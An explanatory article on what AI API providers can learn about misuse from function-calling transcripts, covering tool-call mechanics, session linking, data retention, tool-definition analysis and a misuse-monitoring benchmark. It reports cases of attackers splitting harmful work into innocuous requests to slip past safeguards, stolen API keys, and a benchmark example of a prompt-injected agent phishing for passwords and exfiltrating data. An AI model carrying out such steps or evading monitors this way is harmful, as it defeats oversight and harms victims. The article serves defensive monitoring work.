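# What AI API providers can infer from function-calling transcripts alone

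## What the provider receives when customers run the tools

An AI language model on its own only produces text. Function calling, also known as tool calling or tool use, connects it to other software. A developer describes operations to the model, such as looking up an order or sending an email, and the model can respond with a structured request to run one of them. The developer's software runs the operation and sends the result back as text, and the model continues from there. Most products that companies now sell as AI agents work this way.

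A provider is a company that runs a model and sells access to it through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) are providers. The customer is the developer or organisation whose software calls the API, and it often has users of its own. Providers forbid uses such as fraud, data theft and break-ins, so they have reason to look for them in their traffic. When the customer runs the tools, the provider receives a transcript of the instructions, messages, tool definitions, tool calls and reported results that pass through the API. Nearly all of it is text. The mail server, database or bank account that a tool acts on is outside the provider's systems.

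### One round trip

A hypothetical company's accounts department has built a payments agent on a provider's API. The agent reads invoices and pays them using its only tool, `create_payment(payee, amount, memo)`.

The company's software first sends a request containing the company's instructions to the model, the text of an invoice, and the tool definition. The definition consists of a name, a description in ordinary English, and a schema (a machine-readable list of the parameters and their types).

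The model's response contains a tool call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies that a tool call has a unique `id`, the `name` of the tool and an `input` with the arguments, which here are the payee "Harlow Office Supply", the amount 4,850 and the memo "Invoice 2291". The response also gives `tool_use` as the reason the model stopped, which signals that the software should send back a result. No money has moved yet, because a tool call is only a proposal. Google's *Function calling* uses the word "suggestion" for it.

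The company's software, running on the company's machines, then picks out the tool's name and arguments and can run the matching function. The API doesn't require the software to do what the model proposed. It might first check the payee against a list of approved suppliers, ask a manager, or cap the amount.

If the software continues the conversation, it sends a second request with the original messages, the model's response and a reported result. The reported result repeats the `id` of the call it answers and usually includes content, which can be a string, an image or a document. It may also include an error flag set by the customer's software. Anthropic accepts a result with no content, and some calls never get a result. In the example, the content is one word, "accepted". After reading it, the model either writes that it has paid Harlow Office Supply £4,850 or calls another tool, and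 the process repeats.

OpenAI and Google document the same steps under different labels. OpenAI's *Function calling* lists five steps, and the third is to execute code "on the application side". A `call_id` links each result to its call. Google lists four steps and marks the execution step "Your Responsibility". In a newer copy of Google's guide, *Function calling with the Gemini API*, each call also has an ID.

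The API checks only the form of the results that customers send back. Anthropic rejects a request if a result does not directly follow the call it answers, or if other text comes before the results in the same message. These rules don't check whether the content is accurate, and OpenAI tells developers that they can choose the format of the result string.

The providers' own sample programs include functions that return results without doing a real lookup or action. In Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the weather example sends back "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", a string typed into the program next to a comment marking where the real lookup should go. OpenAI's samples include a `send_email` function that prints the message on the developer's screen instead of emailing it, then returns the status "sent". Google has a thermostat function with a to-do note in place of the code that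 would connect to a thermostat. It returns "success", and the model then tells the user that it has set the thermostat to 20°C.

These examples are teaching aids and deceive nobody. But a provider that received the resulting transcripts would have a record of an email being sent and a thermostat being adjusted, though neither happened. The model's closing sentence doesn't independently confirm either action, because it is based on the reported result.

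### Tools that the provider runs itself

Some tools run on the provider's servers instead. Anthropic hosts a few: web search, web fetch (which retrieves a page), code execution, and a search over tool definitions. When Claude calls one of these, Anthropic's servers carry out the operation and ordinarily put the result into the same response, so the customer doesn't write it. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the IDs of these calls begin with `srvtoolu_`, which distinguishes them from other tool calls in the transcript. Google offers search and code execution tools that work similarly, and Oracle's *Function Tools in OCI Generative AI* also distinguishes functions that the customer executes from tools that the platform hosts.

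When a provider runs a tool, it knows from its own systems that the operation ran, with what input and with what output. Much of the difficulty arises because the provider lacks this knowledge for tools that customers define and run themselves. These tools account for the vast majority of tool-use traffic, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*.

A few tools look like provider-run tools but are run by the customer's software. Anthropic publishes standard definitions for running shell commands, editing files, keeping notes in a memory store, and controlling a desktop or a browser, and it has trained Claude on them. Anthropic's *Tool reference* describes both these and provider-run tools, and a request includes both kinds in the same list. Because the provider knows the standard definitions, it can tell fairly exactly what a shell command would do on an ordinary machine, which is more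 than it can tell about a call to `create_payment`. It is still unclear whether any machine ran the command.

A single response can call both kinds of tool. In an example in *Server tools*, Claude calls web fetch and a customer-run `run_command` tool at the same time. Anthropic waits for the customer to return the command's result before running the fetch. The provider can vouch for the fetched page because its own servers retrieved it, but the command output is whatever the customer sent. In the sample program, that output is a fixed string describing a Linux machine.

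The problem is smaller, but doesn't disappear, when the provider hosts the whole agent. In its Claude Managed Agents service, Anthropic runs the loop and keeps the session's history until the customer deletes it. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, when a hosted agent calls a custom tool, the session reports the call, and the customer runs the tool in its own system and sends back a result, as before. The provider gains the full history in order and, for tools that need permission, a message reading "allow" or "deny". The customer's software sends that message, though, and it need not reflect anyone's judgement. One of the sample programs answers "allow" to every pending call without asking a person.

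### What never arrives

The tool's code stays with the customer. Anthropic says, "Claude never receives your implementation". As far as the provider can tell, `create_payment` might make a bank transfer, add a line to a spreadsheet, or just return "accepted" every time.

The developer's code may also contain information that the transcript leaves out. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the software already has. Its example is a refund tool with no parameters, where the developer's code supplies the order number. It also advises merging functions that always run one after the other. Following this advice gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake, but it also removes from the call some of the facts that an investigator would most want. If the payments company followed it fully, its tool might be `pay_current_invoice()`, and the call would show neither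 the payee nor the amount.

Network traffic between the customer's software and the bank doesn't pass through the provider, so the provider cannot see which address the software contacted, or whether it contacted any. A real bank and a stand-in therefore look the same to the provider.

The key or password the software uses to log in to the bank also normally stays in the software, unless the customer pastes it into a message or an argument. Without it, the provider does not know whose account would pay or whether the login is allowed to move money.

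The provider also can't see human approval that happens after the call. For example, a company may require a manager to sign off every payment over £1,000. If the payment software enforces this rule and the model's instructions don't mention it, the transcript looks the same as it would if nobody supervised the agent.

The provider also may not see what a call changed in the world. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from its public API, including some from agents that appeared to trade cryptocurrency. Anthropic wrote that it could not determine whether anyone executed the trades Claude ordered. It added that an agent that looks autonomous at the API "may have human review downstream that we cannot observe".

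Some of the researchers' uncertainty came from their method, though, because privacy constraints kept them from reading the underlying data by hand. A careful human reader with the whole conversation might have caught signs that the automated classification missed, but would still have had no record from the exchange.

### Who wrote each part

A transcript reads like a single continuous record, but it has several authors, and the provider can answer for only one of them.

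The customer writes the instructions and the tool definitions. If the description of `create_payment` reads "Pays an approved supplier from the operating account", that is what the customer told the model, and no one has checked it. It may well be true, since developers generally want the model to use their tools correctly and so have a reason to describe them accurately.

The customer also sends the messages, whoever first wrote the text in them. The text might come from a user at a keyboard, an incoming email or a supplier's PDF. A message's role label does not reliably show who wrote it. Claude's API places tool results in messages with the role "user", and so do Google's sample programs. In its study of agents, Anthropic also noted that many transcripts contain text from a human who is not steering the conversation, such as a post the model is moderating.

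Reported results are also the customer's statements, even when the customer is honest and the tool connects to a real bank. The word "accepted" may have come from the bank, but the provider receives the customer's copy of the bank's reply, which the customer's software could have shortened or reworded.

Tool calls, by contrast, come from the provider's own model running on the provider's own machines. If the provider logs its responses, it can show that its model proposed a payment of £4,850 to Harlow Office Supply at a certain time, under a certain account. This is the most certain fact in the transcript, though some uncertainty remains.

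Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the API by default does not keep the conversation between requests, so the customer sends the full history each time. The customer can write earlier assistant messages itself, and developers do this for ordinary reasons, such as showing the model an example of a good answer. A `create_payment` call in the history therefore does not prove that the model ever proposed that payment. To prove it, an investigator has to find the original response in the provider's log, most obviously by searching for the call's `id`. Anthropic is testing an option called message threads, in which the API keeps the conversation and the customer sends only what is new. The provider then has its own copy, but deletes it within an hour of the thread's last use.

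Customers can write the start of a response for Claude models up to the 4.5 generation, and the model continues from that text, called a "prefill". The provider's log of the response contains only the continuation, so an investigator who reads it without the request could attribute a line of reasoning to the model when the customer started it. Newer Claude models reject prefills with an error.

Customers can also require the model to call a tool, though the model still writes the arguments. OpenAI has a setting that forces the model to call one specific function, and Google has one that requires a function call in every answer and can limit the choice to a list. The provider can see these settings because they are sent with the request.

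The statement "the model proposed this payment" describes where some text came from, but it doesn't establish whose idea the payment was. If the instructions contain the payee and the amount, the model may have only copied them into the right fields.

### Four situations that produce the same text

Even if the provider has the request, the tool call and the reply "accepted", and has confirmed the call in its own log, at least four different things could have happened.

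- Harlow Office Supply sells printer paper. It sent a genuine invoice, the company's software passed the payment to the bank, and the bank paid it.
- Harlow Office Supply does not exist. Someone in the accounts department made up the supplier, wrote the invoice and opened the account that receives the money. The bank paid this one too.
- The company is trying out a new version of its agent. The payment software is connected to a stand-in bank, which answers "accepted" to any well-formed payment.
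- The company's software puts each payment in a queue for a manager and reports "accepted" as soon as the payment joins the queue. An hour later the manager rejects it. By then the agent has already written that it paid the bill.

The customer doesn't have to lie to the provider in any of these cases. In the case with the manager, "accepted" is even true in a sense, since the queue did accept the payment, but a reader would take the word to mean something else.

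The cases are easier to tell apart if we ask separately what the model proposed, whether the customer's software ran it, what that changed, and whether the change was harmful and someone intended the harm. In every case the model proposed paying £4,850 to Harlow Office Supply for invoice 2291, but the other answers vary.

| Situation | Did the software run it? | What did it change? | Was that harmful and intended? |
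|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice | Yes, at a real bank | £4,850 went to the supplier | No |
| Invented supplier | Yes, at a real bank | £4,850 went to the employee | Yes; the employee intended it, the company did not |
| Test | Yes, at a stand-in bank | At most a line in a test database | No |
| Manager rejects it | No, the payment never left the queue | No money moved | No harm; the intent depends on who put the invoice there |

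The provider's log establishes which tool calls the model proposed. To tell whether the software ran them, the provider relies on what the customer reports, which is evidence but not proof. Even the customer may not know for certain what actually changed, since a bank can accept a payment order at noon and reverse it at three.

Harm and intent depend on facts that the transcript would never contain, such as who controls the receiving account. In the example of the invented supplier, one employee intends the harm, and the company that holds the API account is the victim. If an outsider had forged the invoice and emailed it in, nobody at the company would have meant any harm. In either case, a provider that closed the company's account would be punishing the wrong party.

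Fraudulent intent and financial loss can also occur separately. Suppose someone invents a supplier, and the manager notices and rejects the payment. Someone has still attempted fraud, and a provider may well want to act on that. Or suppose the agent misreads a digit and pays a stranger. The company loses money, though nobody intended it.

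## Joining separate requests into one activity

The payment to Harlow Office Supply took two requests to the API. If the agent handles forty invoices overnight, each in its own conversation, it sends at least eighty requests, and they reach the provider mixed with other customers' traffic. Before anyone can judge what the agent did, the provider has to work out which requests belong together.

Sometimes a single request shows nothing wrong. Suppose an employee splits a false bill for £4,850 into five payments of £970 to avoid the manager's sign-off on payments over £1,000. Each request shows an agent paying a modest invoice. The fraud becomes visible only when someone compares the five requests. A monitor that tracks harm over many steps also needs related requests joined into one record.

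Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives real examples from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One user in Russia was buying goods for government and defence customers in ways that avoided European trade controls. The requests were for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic found each one mundane on its own. In another case, a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people. The instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and according to Anthropic, no single exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money.

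Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it could only choose from cases in which it had joined the separate requests. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often Anthropic fails to connect requests that are part of the same misuse.

Requests can also belong together in different ways. The forty invoice conversations may come from one run of one agent, which makes them a session. Two sessions a week apart may come from the same employee. Two people at different companies may be working on the same fraud. Evidence that settles whether one of these links exists may not settle the others.

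### Why Anthropic can link sessions in its own product

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had "no reliable way" to link independent requests to its public API into sessions. Customers design their own agents, and Anthropic doesn't see the designs. In its study of tool calls, Anthropic therefore examined each call separately, along with any conversation sent with it, and could not reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences.

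Anthropic can follow a piece of work in Claude Code, its coding agent, from start to finish and connect one session with the next, because it writes the software that sends the requests. Anthropic used this to measure how long Claude Code worked before stopping and how often people interrupted it, which it could not do for agents that customers had built. These measurements cover a narrow range of work, since people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming.

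The September report nonetheless follows some operations through hundreds of sessions, but its task was probably different from the study's. The study needed a method that would work automatically across thousands of customers, without anyone reading their data. An investigator who already suspects an account can spend days comparing its sessions and can also look outside the transcript. For example, Anthropic connected about 70 seemingly independent news sites to one operator's account partly because the sites shared web hosting. In its February post, the company called for privacy-preserving ways to link sessions and suggested that the industry work on them together.

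### Matching the repeated history

The most direct clue is the history that customers resend with each request. The provider can search its log for an earlier request that matches the beginning of a new one, and treat the new one as a continuation.

Tool call IDs make this stronger. Two strangers can easily send the same opening text, but an ID that the provider issued in one response should only appear in a later request if the sender had that response. Someone else may have passed it to them, so a matching ID is better evidence that the two texts are connected than that they came from the same person.

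Requests are harder to link when developers shorten the message history. They routinely drop old messages or replace them with a summary, because long histories cost money and a model can only read so much at once. OpenAI offers a version of this on its own servers, called compaction. A request that follows a summary may begin with text that matches no earlier request. If the model wrote the summary, the provider might still find it among the logged responses, but if the customer's own code wrote it, there may be no match.

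Sub-agents make requests harder to join. A lead agent often divides a job among other agents, which start with fresh instructions and no shared history and return their findings as text. To the API provider, one job can appear as a dozen unrelated conversations, several of them running at the same time. Legitimate coding tools work this way, as did a Chinese-speaking espionage group described in Anthropic's report, whose lead agent sent out many sub-agents to survey networks.

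Histories can also fork. An agent that tries three solutions from the same starting point sends three requests with identical beginnings, and the software may discard two of the results. If it does, an investigator who joins all three into one sequence of events will include results the software never acted on.

Where the history fails to connect requests, repeated wording may help. The espionage group saved target lists and standing instructions between sessions, so that each new session could resume with what the earlier ones had collected. Some of the influence operations in the same report reused files of political doctrine almost word for word over hundreds of sessions. But a product with ten thousand users normally sends the same instructions for all of them. Anthropic also found publicly available attack software such as PentAGI, which comes with its own scaffolding, in operations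 it believes were unconnected, so shared wording may only mean that two people downloaded the same program.

### Conversations that the provider stores

A provider that stores conversations doesn't need to guess from the text which requests belong together. OpenAI keeps response data from its Responses API for at least 30 days by default, and keeps objects in its separate Conversations API until the customer deletes them. A later request can refer to the stored conversation, which links the two in OpenAI's records. The same is true of Anthropic's hosted agents and experimental message threads, mentioned earlier, while the stored copy lasts.

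Developers can turn this storage off, and many have good reasons to keep the history in their own database. When they leave it on, each stored conversation contains only the requests the developer chose to group together. If the payments company opens a new conversation for each invoice, the provider gets forty records with nothing to connect them, and the employee's five payments of £970 are in five different records.

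### Identifiers that the customer supplies

OpenAI also recommends, but doesn't require, that customers label each request with a `safety_identifier`. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks for a string unique to each user and recommends hashing the username or email address, which means converting it into a code that doesn't directly reveal the original. Customers can send a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the identifiers help OpenAI block one end user instead of the customer's whole organisation.

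A consistently assigned identifier can show that two sessions came from the same login even when they have no words in common. But the provider has to rely on the customer to assign it correctly. If an app generates a new string at every visit, one person looks like many. If an overnight job sends the company's name with each request, everyone who uploaded an invoice looks like one person. The payments company might send the staff number of whoever submitted the invoice, which would be very useful in the case of the invented supplier. It might just as reasonably send nothing, since the agent has no end user in the usual sense.

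These labels also don't reliably match across customers. One company may hash a person's email address and another their username, so the same person gets two different labels.

Developers have also had financial reasons to leave the field empty. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, explains that the older `user` field also influenced which server handled a request. A developer who sent a different value for each user could lose the discount that OpenAI gives on repeated text. OpenAI has since split the field in two, one for routing and one for tracking users.

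Requests can also reach a provider through a gateway, a service that forwards developers' requests to several model providers through one interface. Vercel's *Safety identifiers* shows how a developer using its gateway can supply an identifier with a request. A copy of OpenRouter's *User tracking* on an unofficial site describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenRouter uses the developer's label to create a hashed identity that it sends to the provider. Requests without a label share one identity for the account. The provider then sees what looks like one very active user, and if it blocks that user for one person's behaviour, the block can affect everyone else on the account.

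### Accounts, payments and network addresses

A request to a provider's API normally arrives with a credential, usually an API key, which is a secret string that works like a password for software. The provider uses the key to identify which account to charge. The provider may also hold an email address, payment details, the date the account opened and the network addresses the requests came from. None of this information depends on the transcript's contents, so the provider can use it to connect conversations that share no text.

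Anthropic relies a good deal on such signals to find groups of accounts run by services that resell access. It then tries to identify the organisation behind a group instead of banning accounts one at a time. When it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require the account holder to verify their identity.

These signals are messy for ordinary customers. Everyone in an office may share a network address, and agents running in the same cloud data centre may have neighbouring ones. A remote employee on a company VPN can appear to be in another country. A large firm may have a dozen accounts on different payment cards, and a consultancy may build agents for ten clients on one account. The provider also may not deal with the customer directly. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names the cloud company as the data processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock and for the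 version that Google manages on its cloud, and refers customers to that company for the retention terms.

Wrongdoers also share infrastructure. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts for illicit distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model without permission. It says some of those accounts also relayed requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who assumed that shared accounts meant a shared owner would have mistaken the three companies for one.

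The opposite caution applies to a case involving a military drone swarm. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers, but the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Even a correct link between accounts may not be evidence that the work done on any particular one was harmful.

### Work spread over several providers

A provider that correctly links every related request in its own logs can still miss most of an operation. In the dating-app case, Claude conducted the automated conversations. Another company's model suggested replies to the real people the studio had hired for video calls, and a third model produced images. Anthropic saw about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, but still had to pass details to the other providers so they could investigate their parts.

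Companies often split work between models for innocent reasons. They send simple tasks to a cheap model, switch to a second provider when the first is down, or run a small model on their own machines for confidential material. If the payments company used one provider's model to read invoices and another's to order payments, neither provider would see both the suspicious invoice and the payment. A provider also may not see what happens after a refusal. Anthropic describes a platform whose developers used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so a refusal in Anthropic's log didn't mean that the user had gone without an answer.

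### When the account holder is somebody else

In one of the biology cases in the September report, an account had used Claude to write a grant proposal for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic found that the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, not to a virologist, as the proposal suggested. The customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and the proposal was about an hour's work by one of them.

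If the provider had treated the account as one person, it would have attributed every customer's requests to a single virologist. One customer's harmless purpose might then have excused another's request or made it look sinister. A provider that links requests therefore also has to separate those made by different people. Differences in conversation history, language and subject can help, although one person may also work in two languages on several subjects.

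Stolen keys cause a different error, because the provider's records attribute the thief's activity to the key's rightful owner. Anthropic lists this "cover" among the things a thief gains. It reports that in the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took an AI key from one victim and used it for roughly three weeks against other organisations, so that victim would appear in the log to be the attacker. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers' systems, not its own.

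A sudden change in how an API key is used can be a sign of theft. If a key that has been used to pay invoices for a year is suddenly used to probe a retailer's servers, theft is a good guess. But the company may have started a new project, or a security team may have borrowed the key. The provider can ask the account holder, who is much more likely to know.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers believed that Kimi was answering. If so, the false account identities hid both Moonshot and the customers, who had never chosen to deal with Anthropic. Anthropic also says that Xiaomi saved its users' sessions with another model and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. A replayed coding session could look live, although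 the work in it had happened earlier and with a different model. Anthropic is accusing competitors, and outsiders can't check its attributions against the private logs, but these methods are plausible whoever used them.

### What the provider keeps, and for how long

These comparisons require stored records. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days unless the customer uses a feature with longer storage, the two have agreed otherwise, the law requires longer storage, or Anthropic needs the data to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, with exceptions for legal requirements and preventing harm. Those logs can contain prompts, responses, and the scores OpenAI's classifiers gave them.

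Many frauds last longer than the 30-day retention period. If the employee makes the five false payments over the first two weeks of a month and the bank raises the alarm on day 35, the record of the earliest payment may already be gone, unless a monitor had flagged it. Anthropic's sweep for biological research linked to adversarial states covered 30 days of activity and found roughly 35 separate efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The sweep would presumably have missed a project that paused for those 30 days.

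Some customers have a zero data retention agreement. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that under its version, the company does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer. OpenAI requires approval for its version, which keeps customer content out of the abuse monitoring logs and forces the Responses API's storage setting to off. OpenAI also makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

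Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic reserves the right to keep data to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them. Several parts of OpenAI's API still store data, and OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

Under zero retention, automated checks still run on each request while the provider processes it. Since the customer resends the history, a check on the tenth request may cover all ten steps, so the provider may still detect a harmful sequence within one intact conversation. But it can't compare today's session with last week's or run an improved monitor over old traffic. When the bank calls, the provider can't look up the ID of the `create_payment` call to confirm that its model proposed the payment. The company may hand over its own copy of the transcript,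 but the provider has no copy to check it against.

In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported regions access to AI models and used a zero-retention service that hid the content. Anthropic's classifier had blocked requests connected with research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Investigators could not tell from the block alone who was behind the requests, but the platform's developers had also used Claude through accounts outside the zero-retention service. Anthropic banned the accounts it found in May 2026. The operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners.

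Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in effect since 9 June 2026, requires it to keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models, the Mythos class, for 30 days, even for customers who otherwise have zero retention. One reason it gives is that attackers can send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets through. Reviewers can read the text only through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and the system logs every access.

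### The case for not keeping it

Customers have serious reasons to object. A bank's transcripts may include account records, a law firm's may include privileged advice, and a drug company's may include safety reports that only certain people may read. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that when a new outside company holds the data, a business may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Those whose details appear in the transcripts usually have no say; Harlow Office Supply, for example, never agreed to let an AI company keep its bank details for a month.

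Anthropic's account of the rerouted requests supports the privacy case with a real example. According to Anthropic, the requests contained names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords, often from people who didn't know that Anthropic was receiving anything. Text that helps an investigator trace a crime can also expose many bystanders, and a provider can't leak text it has already deleted.

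Both companies have proposed ways to compare sessions without holding readable transcripts. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing. The content stays in storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer has. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI the category and severity of an alert without the text. OpenAI can act on the alert, and the customer may share the text if it wants to appeal. OpenAI's current terms also allow it to withdraw zero retention for a given model from a particular customer after written notice. Under one form of withdrawal, called Safety Retention, OpenAI staff may read content that the classifiers flag.

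Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also let customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud storage, with a phased introduction from autumn 2026. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on two of the covered models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Flags go to the customer, whose staff review them. This suits a bank whose key has been stolen or an employer with a dishonest accounts clerk, but it works less well when the company itself is committing the fraud, because the staff who receive a flag may have caused it.

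Under either scheme, the provider sees a short label instead of the transcript. The label is enough to prompt a question but gives the provider little to check the answer against. Neither announcement explains how the automated systems would link the parts of an operation split between two unrelated customers, each with its own storage and keys.

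## Reading tool definitions and proposed arguments

Suppose the provider has found all forty of the payments agent's overnight conversations and put them in order. The tool definition is a sensible place to start, because the customer wrote it before the agent did anything. `create_payment(payee, amount, memo)` shows that the software sends money out and that the model chooses the recipient and amount.

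### What a definition gives away

A purpose-built tool reveals a domain and an action the model could take. An investigator can often learn more from the parameters than from the name. A tool called `update_supplier` could change anything in a supplier's record, but if one of its parameters is `bank_account`, the model may be able to redirect every future payment to that supplier.

The other tools in the request also help show what the application is for. `create_payment` beside `read_invoice` looks like an accounts department. `create_payment` beside `find_person` and `send_text_message` is more ambiguous. An investigator might suspect a scam, but a charity that sends emergency grants could use the same tools.

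A general tool reveals far less. The definition of `run_command(command)` is the same whether the customer is sorting photographs or breaking into a hospital's network, and so is the definition of a tool that operates a web browser. An investigator learns that the customer has given the model broad access, but almost nothing about why. A general tool also makes the rest of the list less informative, because an agent with a browser can pay somebody through a bank's website even if it has no payment tool.

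### Sorting tools by their descriptions

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) tried this kind of reading on 177,436 publicly listed tools from 19,388 servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Each server is a small program that offers one or more tools. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the tools using their published descriptions. It labelled the field of work each tool supports, using the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks, and whether the tool lets an agent read data, analyse data or change something in the outside world. It also labelled whether each server gives access to a limited environment, such as one company's API, or an unlimited one, such as the web.

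People with postgraduate degrees in machine learning then labelled samples of 100. They agreed with the model on 81% of labels for reading, analysing or changing, 78% for field of work, and 72% for limited or unlimited access. Agreement was 83% in a separate classification of payment tools.

The 78% is less impressive than it looks because the model put 67% of all the tools under software and IT, so giving that answer every time would match the model on about two-thirds of them. The people also often disagreed with each other. They scored 0.32 for field of work on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the error therefore comes from ambiguous descriptions, and a better model wouldn't remove it. Labels for narrower tasks were even less reliable, and Stein used only the broadest level.

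Errors of this size may be tolerable in a count of thousands of tools, particularly if mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. They matter more when a provider is assessing one customer. If people and the model disagree on about one payment label in six, the label alone is a poor reason to accuse that customer.

Agreement also shows only that a person and a model read the same words the same way. A `sync_contacts` tool that secretly copies the contacts to a stranger would get the same label as one that only syncs them. The study covered public listings, which would not include a tool a company wrote for its own accounts department.

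The approach works best for narrow tools with an obvious function. Stein used it to track servers that can make payments, whose number rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But developers are increasingly downloading more general tools. Servers that give access to unlimited environments grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the sixteen months of the study, and attackers used general code-running tools for cyber espionage in 2025. The download figures suggest that definitions are becoming a weaker guide to what agents do, though they don't show how often agents used the tools.

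Stein accepts that the method "cannot meaningfully track and classify actions done with general-purpose tools", and suggests also studying the written workflows that developers publish for their agents. A provider already receives something similar in the customer's instructions. If the customer tells the model to resize product photos using the command line, the investigator can compare the commands with that purpose, though it is only the customer's own account.

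### What the arguments add

With a general tool, nearly all the information is in the argument. A `run_command` call that lists the files in a folder of invoices uses the same definition as one that copies a customer database to an outside address, but a reader can easily tell them apart by their commands. With a narrow tool, the argument supplies the details, such as a payment of £4,850 to Harlow Office Supply for invoice 2291.

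The provider can also check arguments against its own log, which makes them the strongest evidence in the transcript.

A few values in a tool call's arguments can reveal more about a project's likely use than a general description of the software. The Russian freelancers with the drone swarm used Claude Code, which saves files through tool calls, so the text of each file is an argument. According to Anthropic, their software could select targets from a list that included "person", and they repeatedly used a fixed point in Ukraine's Donetsk region for its demonstration strike. Without those details, software that coordinates a group of small aircraft could have been for surveying farms. In a case from China, someone building a simulation of attacks on air defences changed its default scenario partway through to twelve targets in Taiwan.

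What a user asks the model to remove can be revealing. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic found that Claude had, at his request, removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. The edit shows this deletion, but an investigator who saw only the finished code might not know the check had ever existed.

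Other arguments only refer to something the provider can't see. `delete_record(id=88213)` identifies a record but doesn't show whose it is. A command to run `nightly.py` tells an investigator little unless they know what the file contains. The log includes the contents if the model wrote the file in an earlier call, but probably not if an employee wrote it on a laptop last year. The model can also make up an argument, such as an email address that belongs to nobody.

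### When the argument is the harmful product

For most tools, the argument describes a harm that hasn't happened yet. If the payment software discards the call, nobody loses £4,850. Malware is an exception. If the model calls `write_file` with a working program that records everything a victim types, the customer has the program as soon as the response arrives. Even if the customer's software ignores the call, the customer can copy the program out of the response.

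A provider that finds such a call can therefore say that its model supplied malware, without knowing whether the customer's software ran anything. It can test whether the program is malicious by running it on an isolated machine.

In a similar case reported by Anthropic, an Iranian operator used free Claude accounts to build surveillance software aimed at people in Iran, including a program that recorded keystrokes while the Telegram messaging app was in use. Anthropic says the operator used Claude to build and test these tools, not to run live attacks, so any attacks would not appear in the transcripts.

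A single argument doesn't always contain the finished product. Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian operator's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards did less well when the work arrived in smaller pieces that looked like ordinary web development. An investigator then has to put the pieces together before identifying any malware.

A harmful program doesn't prove that the user has a harmful purpose, since security researchers write malware to check that antivirus software catches it. A provider may still decide to forbid the program for all users, so that it has to judge only the text. It can't judge payments by their text alone, because a fraudulent payment and an honest one can have exactly the same arguments.

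Some text falls between the two. An email that impersonates the IT department and asks staff for their passwords is complete as text, but it harms no one until somebody sends it. Whether the draft counts as misuse depends on the provider's rule, and the choice of rule affects how well a monitor appears to perform.

### A benchmark for catching harm in progress

For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts to test how well monitors detect harm and how well they time their detection. The transcripts cover two kinds of misuse. In one, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless separately. In the other, known as prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The set also includes harmless transcripts and ones in which the agent refuses.

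Earlier tests mostly measured whether a monitor flagged a transcript at all. Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the first flag fell inside what they call the harm window. This window starts with the agent's first commitment to a harmful act and ends with the tool call that carries out the overall goal.

In one of their examples, the user wants a company's financial data. The agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, but this doesn't open the window, because under the researchers' rules a draft harms nobody. The window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. The agent then collects the passwords and logs in as an employee. The window closes at message 68, when the agent emails the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would have stopped an agent that had done nothing wrong, while a flag at message 71 would have come after the data was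 sent.

The researchers tried 17 monitor configurations. Most were general language models that were given different prompts and rated suspicion from 1 to 10. The others were guard models, which are ready-made safety classifiers.

The main measure of detection was AUC, the area under a curve that plots harmful cases caught against false alarms as the threshold for a flag changes. AUC is also the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

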